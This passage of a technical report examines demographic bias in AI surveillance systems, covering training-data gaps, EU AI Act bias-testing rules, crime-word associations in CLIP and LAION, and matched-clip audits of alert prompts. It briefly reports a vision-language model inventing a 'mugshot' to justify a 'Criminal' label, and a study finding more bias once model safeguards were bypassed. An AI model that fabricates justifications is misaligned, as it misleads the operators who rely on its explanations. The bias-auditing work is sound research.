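| Children in the training data, *ChildBot* | 56.5% → 74.3% | Adults: 87.4% → 86.3% |
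| Anonymised embeddings, Fioresi and colleagues, Smarthome | Women: 65.2% → 66.5% | Men: 70.9% → 70.0% |

Jang and colleagues kept the number of people in the training data the same, so older participants replaced young ones. Accuracy rose 9.9 points for older people and fell 2.9 points for young people. A developer who adds older people without removing young ones may avoid most of the loss.

Computer-generated videos of older people are cheaper than recordings of real ones. *ElderSim* (2020) modelled 13 older people and two younger ones from motion recordings and generated 462,000 videos of them in virtual homes. It tested the videos with three networks and Jang and colleagues' recordings. When the networks were trained on recordings of real young adults in the same apartment, adding the generated videos raised accuracy for older people by only 0.1 to 2.4 points, much less than recordings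 of real older people had in Jang and colleagues' experiment.

The gain for older people was larger, 2.8 to 16.4 points, when the real training clips came from NTU RGB+D, which was filmed in a laboratory. Young people also gained 2.8 to 13.4 points with those clips, and for two of the three networks the gap between old and young barely changed or narrowed by less than a point. The generated homes probably helped more than the generated older people, at least for the network that analyses the full picture.

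Artificial data worked much better for wheelchair users. *WheelPose* fine-tuned the detector on 70,000 generated pictures, which raised the detector's average precision for finding real wheelchair users from 35.2 to 69.5 and its score for locating their joints from 63.1 to 67.9. Generated pictures of people without wheelchairs lowered both scores, so the improvement came from showing wheelchair users rather than from having more pictures. Artificial data seems to help most when the original training data contains hardly anyone from the group.

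Fioresi and colleagues changed the embeddings instead of the footage. They added a small network to a frozen video model and gave it still frames from the same clip. They trained the network to make the embeddings of these frames dissimilar, which removes what the frames have in common, such as clothes and skin colour, while keeping the embeddings usable for identifying the action. The accuracy gap between women and men shrank from 9.4 to 5.4 points on the first skewed version of NTU RGB+D and from 5.8 to 3.5 on Smarthome. However, 0.9 points of the 2.3-point reduction on Smarthome came from lower accuracy for men, not higher accuracy for women.

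Developers can also reweight the clips they have. If a dataset contains 950 clips of younger people and 50 of older people, counting each error on an older person 19 times gives both groups equal influence on training. Reweighting costs nothing, but it cannot help a group with no clips, and none of these studies measured its effect on accuracy by group. It is unlikely to work as well as adding 900 more clips of older people, because the network still learns from the same 50 and may memorise them.

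### Group labels and the law

Measuring accuracy by group requires recording which group each person belongs to. European data protection law treats information about ethnic origin and health as especially sensitive, and organisations may process it only on narrow grounds. Skin tone can reveal ethnic origin, and a wheelchair can reveal information about health. The law does not put age and sex in this category, so skin tone and disability are the hardest to record.

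Article 10 of the EU AI Act pulls in the other direction. It requires providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them, to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and to take measures against them. The EU has since amended the act through Regulation 2026/1744, which it published on 24 July 2026, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026). A new Article 4a lets these providers process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct such biases. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists several conditions:

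- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not achieve the purpose.
- Technical limits restrict any re-use of the data.
- The provider protects the data with state-of-the-art security.
- The provider deletes the data once the bias has been corrected.

The law firm DLA Piper notes that all the safeguards must be met. The permission also extends to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, which matters here because fight and fall detectors may not all count as high-risk.

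The amendment postponed the duties in Article 10 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Leaseurope, a European leasing industry body. The amendments are already in force, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Developers therefore seem to be allowed to test with sensitive data well before they have to examine their data for bias.

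The condition about synthetic data gives audits like the one in Delft some legal weight, because a provider is not allowed to use real people's data to look for a bias that generated clips can reveal. A provider could object that two of the five networks hardly recognised the generated actions, and that tests under uniform lighting are weak evidence of how a system performs on a street at night. Both objections are reasonable, but the provider would have to make them separately for each system, since the first would not hold for a network that recognises generated clips well.

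One good reason for strict limits is that a police archive recording the ethnic origin and disabilities of everyone in its test footage would be dangerous if leaked or used for another purpose. Băltărețu and colleagues also warn that others could misuse auditing tools to rank people by demographics in surveillance.

Using a model to infer people's groups doesn't avoid the problem, because the inferred labels are sensitive data too, and they can be too inaccurate to use. When Elobaid used Qwen 2.5 Omni to classify the skin type of people in Casual Conversations V2, it labelled 99.8% of them type III. Gemini 2.5 Flash was within one type of the correct one for 87.8%, which might be accurate enough to compare the lightest skin with the darkest, but not to compare neighbouring types.

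Hiring participants who state their own group and agree to its use in tests is slower but more reliable. Once a provider corrects an accuracy gap and deletes the group labels under the deletion rule, it can't use them to check whether the gap returns in next year's model. If participants have agreed to long-term use, the provider may be able to rely on their consent instead of Article 4a and keep the same test.

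## Testing for stereotypes learned from web data

If two men are waiting harmlessly outside a station at night and a system raises an alert for only one of them because of his skin, beard or clothes, most accuracy figures won't reveal the fault. A test of named actions measures how well the system recognises walking or falling, not how often it labels harmless people "criminal" or "suspicious". The false alarm rate can reveal the fault only if it is broken down by group.

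### From a caption to an alert

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of such associations in a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images that developers have used to train open versions of CLIP. They used software to find almost 200 million people in the images and label their apparent gender and ethnicity. They then selected the images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of these images with its share of the whole collection.

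| Group | Change in share among images with crime words |
|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

Men's share rose by 57%. A caption describes the whole picture, so some of these people may be victims, police officers or actors. The ethnicity labels are also uncertain, since even the two people who checked a sample agreed with a kappa of only 0.65.

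If crime words appear more often with pictures of Black men, skin colour helps CLIP to predict those words during training. The embedding of any Black man's picture can then move slightly closer to the embeddings of those words. Girrbach and colleagues confirmed that CLIP models pick up gender associations from their training data in this way. How often a word appeared with women or men in the captions accounted for 60% to 70% of the variation in the models' gender associations. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few captions combined the relevant words with people who were not white.

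A vague prompt can turn a small association into an alert, because CLIP's scale factor of 100 magnifies small differences in similarity. In an invented example, a picture of a man waiting has a similarity of 0.23 to "a suspicious person" and 0.24 to "a person waiting", which gives "suspicious" a probability of 27%. For a second man in the same pose, a learned association adds 0.02 to the similarity with "a suspicious person", which raises that probability to 73%. With a threshold of 50%, only the second man triggers an alert. Replacing "a suspicious person" with "a person climbing over a gate" would be much safer. If the new prompt's similarity to the picture is 0.15, adding 0.02 still leaves its probability below 0.1%.

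Models that answer in words can also give false reasons for their answers. *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a model that labelled a picture of an African man "Criminal" and justified the label by wrongly calling the picture a "mugshot". An operator who read only the explanation might have mistaken it for evidence.

### Crime labels on photographs of faces

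In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, CLIP's developers tested the model for stereotypes by having it label 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by ethnicity. The possible labels were 14 combinations of ethnicity and gender, four non-human labels such as "animal", and three crime-related labels ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person").

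CLIP gave one of the three crime labels to 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women. By ethnicity, the rate was 24.9% for white faces, 24.4% for Indian, 19.7% for Middle Eastern, 16.4% for Black and 1.3% for East Asian faces. Black faces had the highest rate of non-human labels, at about 14%.

The high rate for white faces is surprising given the captions in LAION-400M, although CLIP was trained on a different collection of images. The list of labels may partly explain it. A picture of a Black man might match "Black man" more closely than any crime label, whereas a picture of a white man might match "white man" less closely because people seldom mention that someone is white. *VisBias* (2025) found that newer models also used "White" for white people far less often than they used "Black" or "Asian" for people in those groups.

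In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) compared open CLIP models trained on 400 million image-text pairs with models of the same design trained on 2 billion. They tested them on studio portraits of 597 people with neutral expressions and identical grey T-shirts, and replaced the 14 ethnicity and gender labels with a single label, "human being". The table shows the share of men labelled "criminal", with the smaller training set first.

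| Group | ViT-B-32, smaller model | ViT-B-16, smaller model | ViT-L-14, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 99% → 80% | 89% → 49% | 12% → 77% |
| Latino men | 98% → 51% | 84% → 38% | 2% → 71% |
| White men | 89% → 33% | 63% → 27% | 8% → 61% |
| Asian men | 89% → 10% | 42% → 10% | 0% → 29% |

More data lowered the rate in the smaller models and raised it in the larger one. Treatment could become less equal even when the rate fell. In ViT-B-32, the gap between Black and white men grew from 10 to 46 percentage points.

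The increase in the larger model is also less dramatic than it looks, because for Black men the probability of "criminal" rose by 63 points while that of "suspicious person" fell by 65. A system that raised an alert for either label would have treated Black men much as before. The combined probability of the two labels rose by 55 points for white women and fell by 50 for Asian men.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that using different labels, or even replacing "human being" with a synonym, could easily reverse their results. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that more data generally increases such bias. It is good evidence that more data doesn't reliably remove it, since all three models labelled Black men "criminal" more often than the other men with both training sets.

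### Asking whether to call the police

Jain and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, “Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police”*, used 928 real videos from Amazon Ring home cameras in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York. Unlike portraits, these videos show behaviour that can be judged. Each video showed one person, and annotators recorded the activity, the person's gender and skin tone, and whether it was night. Just over 39% of the videos showed a theft or a break-in.

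The team gave three models up to ten frames from each video and asked whether a crime was happening and, separately, whether someone should call the police. They repeated each question three times. The figures for GPT-4's "yes" answers leave out its refusals.

| | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", a crime is happening | 0.5% | 0% | 12% |
| "Yes", call the police | 20% | 46% | 44% |
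| "Yes", call the police, when the video showed no crime | 12% | 39% | 43% |
| Refused the police question | 81% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini never reported a crime, yet it recommended calling the police for almost half of the videos. Claude hardly distinguished between videos with and without a crime. With the other recorded factors held equal, darkness raised the chance of a recommendation by 33 to 48 percentage points across all three models, more than theft did for any of them.

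None of the models recommended calling the police significantly more often for people with darker skin. Gemini did so about six percentage points less often for them, partly because it gave more ambiguous answers. The neighbourhood seemed to matter more, although the prompts didn't mention it. GPT-4 was an estimated 31 points less likely to recommend calling the police in an entirely white neighbourhood than in one with no white residents, and Gemini was 16 points less likely.

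Jain and colleagues' simpler comparisons don't clearly support their conclusion that the models are biased against minority neighbourhoods. Among videos without a crime, all three models recommended calling the police about equally often in majority-white and other neighbourhoods. Among videos with a crime, Gemini did so for 65% of those from majority-white neighbourhoods and 52% of those from other neighbourhoods. The neighbourhood effect isn't firmly established, but it is worth testing again.

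GPT-4's refusals make its results even harder to interpret. The team asked it 2,784 times and got 538 answers. It recommended calling the police in 109 of them, which is 20% of the answers but 4% of the requests. It also refused more often in neighbourhoods with fewer white residents. A developer who reworded the prompt to avoid refusals would get answers that the study never measured. In one *VisBias* test, several models showed more bias once their safeguards were bypassed, although GPT-4o and GPT-4V did not.

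### Whether newer models do better

The models in the Ring study are long out of date. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested eight others, including GPT-5.2, on 1,505 cropped photographs of faces. Nine multiple-choice questions dealt with crime and policing, such as whether the person posed a security threat, looked suspicious or was more likely a police officer or a suspect. The right answer to eight of them was "cannot tell". The ninth asked about an object that could be mistaken for a weapon, and the right answer was "no". The researchers also asked the models for free-text answers, which another model checked for bias based on appearance.

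| Model | Right answers, crime and policing | Biased free-text answers, crime and policing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-reasoning | 86.4% | 2.5% |
| Ovis2.5 | 84.3% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.8% | 6.4% |
| InternVL3 | 79.3% | 9.5% |
| CogVLM | 68.6% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 45.7% | 8.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 26.2% | 23.4% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 7.0% | 13.7% |

GPT-5.2 supports the view that later models are less biased, but Qwen3-VL is evidence against it, having done much worse than its predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL, at nearly the same size. Part of that decline may be harmless, because the test counts "no" as a wrong answer to the question about a security threat, even though "no" would not trigger an alert. A developer also needs to know how often the model gives the accusing answer.

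On the crime and policing questions, the rate of accusing or otherwise unfavourable answers differed between ethnic groups by an average of only 2.1 percentage points across the models. A small difference can still be important if such answers are rare. On healthcare questions, InternVL3 gave unfavourable answers for 0.1% of Asian faces and 0.9% of Black faces, a ninefold difference. Khazaie and colleagues don't report margins of error, so this difference may be partly due to chance.

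The best evidence that stereotypes may have little effect on newer systems comes from tests on text. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) gave eleven language models transcripts of emergency calls, some of which described the suspect as a Black man. Three of the five scenarios, including a stabbing and a street fight, showed no overall effect. The other two showed effects in opposite directions. In the most racially loaded scenario, the description most often made the models treat the call as less urgent. This result contradicts the simple stereotype, but treating a call as less urgent could delay help for a victim.

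In *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception* (2025), assigning GPT-5.1 a Black persona changed its safety judgements of the same street images by 10.4 percentage points, mostly towards seeing them as unsafe. The persona was in the prompt rather than the images, so the change may reflect how the model expects Black residents to feel. *Aligning to What?* (2025) found that training Llama 3 and Mistral on human preferences, a common way to improve models' behaviour, hardly changed their covert racial bias in a text-only test. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on larger datasets reproduced subtler human prejudices about faces.

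These results suggest that some later models are much less biased, but a developer can't assume that a particular upgrade will be. None of the tests covers the strongest models on sale in December 2026. Except for the Ring videos, the test images differ greatly from surveillance footage. A face fills a cropped portrait, but a ceiling camera may show only a few pixels of it, along with a hood, a way of walking and a dark street. Bias linked to faces might be weaker in such footage, and bias linked to clothing or place stronger.

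### Testing alerts with matched clips

A developer can measure the problem directly with matched clips, which differ in only one attribute of the person. Băltărețu and colleagues rendered such clips for their Delft audit of action names. They decided against AI video generators, which may introduce other differences between clips. Their method would need some changes to test alerts:

1. Choose harmless behaviour that people might misread, such as waiting by a gate, looking into parked cars or running for a train. Render each movement at the height, resolution and lighting of the real camera.
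2. Change one attribute at a time, such as skin tone, apparent age or a headscarf. Vary face shape too, because Birhane and colleagues saw signs in a preliminary analysis that "criminal" labels were linked to facial width and cheekbones.
3. Run the exact prompt the system will use, along with several other wordings. Repeat each run, since Gemini's three answers about the same Ring video differed in 9.9% of cases.
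4. Compare alert rates, and count refusals and ambiguous answers separately for each group.
5. Add matched clips of real offences, because a system can also miss more offences by one group.

A model's answers may depend on the wording of the question as well as on the person shown. In *Ask Me Again Differently*, Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) asked five small open models about 100 character traits in 5,010 photographs of faces, using five wordings such as "Is the person…?" and "Does the person look…?". The wording significantly changed the answers.

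The models' overall bias scores ranged from 98 to 100 out of 100, but these scores are hard to interpret. A trait counted as biased for an attribute such as age if any one of the five wordings produced a statistically significant difference. If the five tests were independent, an unbiased model would be counted as biased on about 23% of the traits (1 − 0.95⁵) by chance. With thousands of photographs, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Developers should therefore report the size of each difference and correct for the number of wordings tested.

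As an invented example, suppose a developer renders 400 harmless movements, each with light and dark skin, and tests three prompts.

| Prompt | Alerts, light skin | Alerts, dark skin | Alert only with light skin | Alert only with dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this person suspicious?" | 40 (10%) | 64 (16%) | 8 | 32 |
| "Is this person about to commit a crime?" | 12 (3%) | 18 (4.5%) | 3 | 9 |
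| "Is this person climbing over the gate?" | 4 (1%) | 5 (1.25%) | 1 | 2 |

With the first prompt, the answer changed for 40 movements, 32 in one direction and 8 in the other. If skin tone made no difference, about 20 should go each way, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about twice in 10,000 tests. This is strong evidence of bias. The system is 1.6 times as likely to raise an alert for a harmless person with dark skin as for one with lighter skin. The second prompt has a similar ratio, 1.5, but its changes split 9 to 3, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The developer needs more clips before drawing a conclusion.

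Changing the shirt instead of the skin tone, the control that the Delft audit lacked, is useful here too. Suppose changing the shirt alters 22 answers to the first prompt, 12 in one direction and 10 in the other. Then only the change of skin tone shifts the answers mainly in one direction.

Matched images can also reveal when a model describes evidence that isn't in the picture. Jain and colleagues cite Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), who used AI-generated scenes related to crime and found that models' captions for Black men were more likely to mention violence or weapons that weren't there. A system that writes captions and then scores them would carry such an error into the alert.

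### Comparing the remedies

The easiest remedy is to add a harmless label that fits the people the system mislabels. CLIP's developers found that it was especially likely to give children crime-related or non-human labels, so they added the label "child".

| Age | Crime-related or non-human label, original list | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |

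This is a large effect for one word, but it hardly helped adults. For a station, comparable additions might be "a person waiting for a train" or "a person looking for their keys".

A further step is to remove labels that judge character. A system that compares clips with a fixed list of labels can't label anyone "criminal" if the word isn't on the list. But the stereotype remains in the embeddings and could still affect a label such as "stealing". Removing "suspicious" also means that operators receive no alerts for vague unease. Some may regret this, but annotators could not have labelled it reliably anyway.

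A narrower prompt has the model report visible events instead of making judgements. Mustafa and Husain did this with their fixed list of police events, and had the models identify people only by role, such as officer or member of the public. This limits what a model can write about a person, but the model can still report events that never happened. The effect on different groups is unknown because the annotators did not record people's ethnicity, gender or age.

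A narrow prompt is also useless if the model can't recognise the event. When CLIP's developers tested it on surveillance images, it identified the general scene in 91.8% of cases but did little better than guessing on small details, such as whether someone was standing in the corner.

Debiasing embeddings changes the model's output instead of the prompt. In a simple version, the developer embeds many matched clips, averages the difference between the two groups, and scales the result to length 1. This gives a direction v, which the program removes from every clip's embedding z:

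new z = z − (z · v) × v

Suppose that z · v is 0.1 for one man and −0.1 for the other, and that the sentence "a suspicious person" has a value of 0.1 in this direction. The direction then adds 0.01 to the first man's similarity and subtracts 0.01 from the second man's. Removing v eliminates this difference of 0.02, which is enough to move the probability from 27% to 73% in the earlier example.

The calculation removes only the component along that one direction, and it may discard information that the system needs to recognise actions. It also requires access to the embeddings, which a company that rents a model such as GPT-5.2 doesn't have. The nearest measured result comes from Fioresi and colleagues, who used a more elaborate method to narrow the gap between women and men in action recognition. The size of the effect on suspicion is unknown.

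Domingos and colleagues added a final step with a deliberate "criminal bias" to counter the models' bias towards normality. It raised the F1 score for detecting anomalies in low-resolution video by 11.8 points. Such a step could add false alerts equally for everyone, or mostly for people whom the model already associates with crime. A developer can check which happens by running the same matched clips with and without the step.
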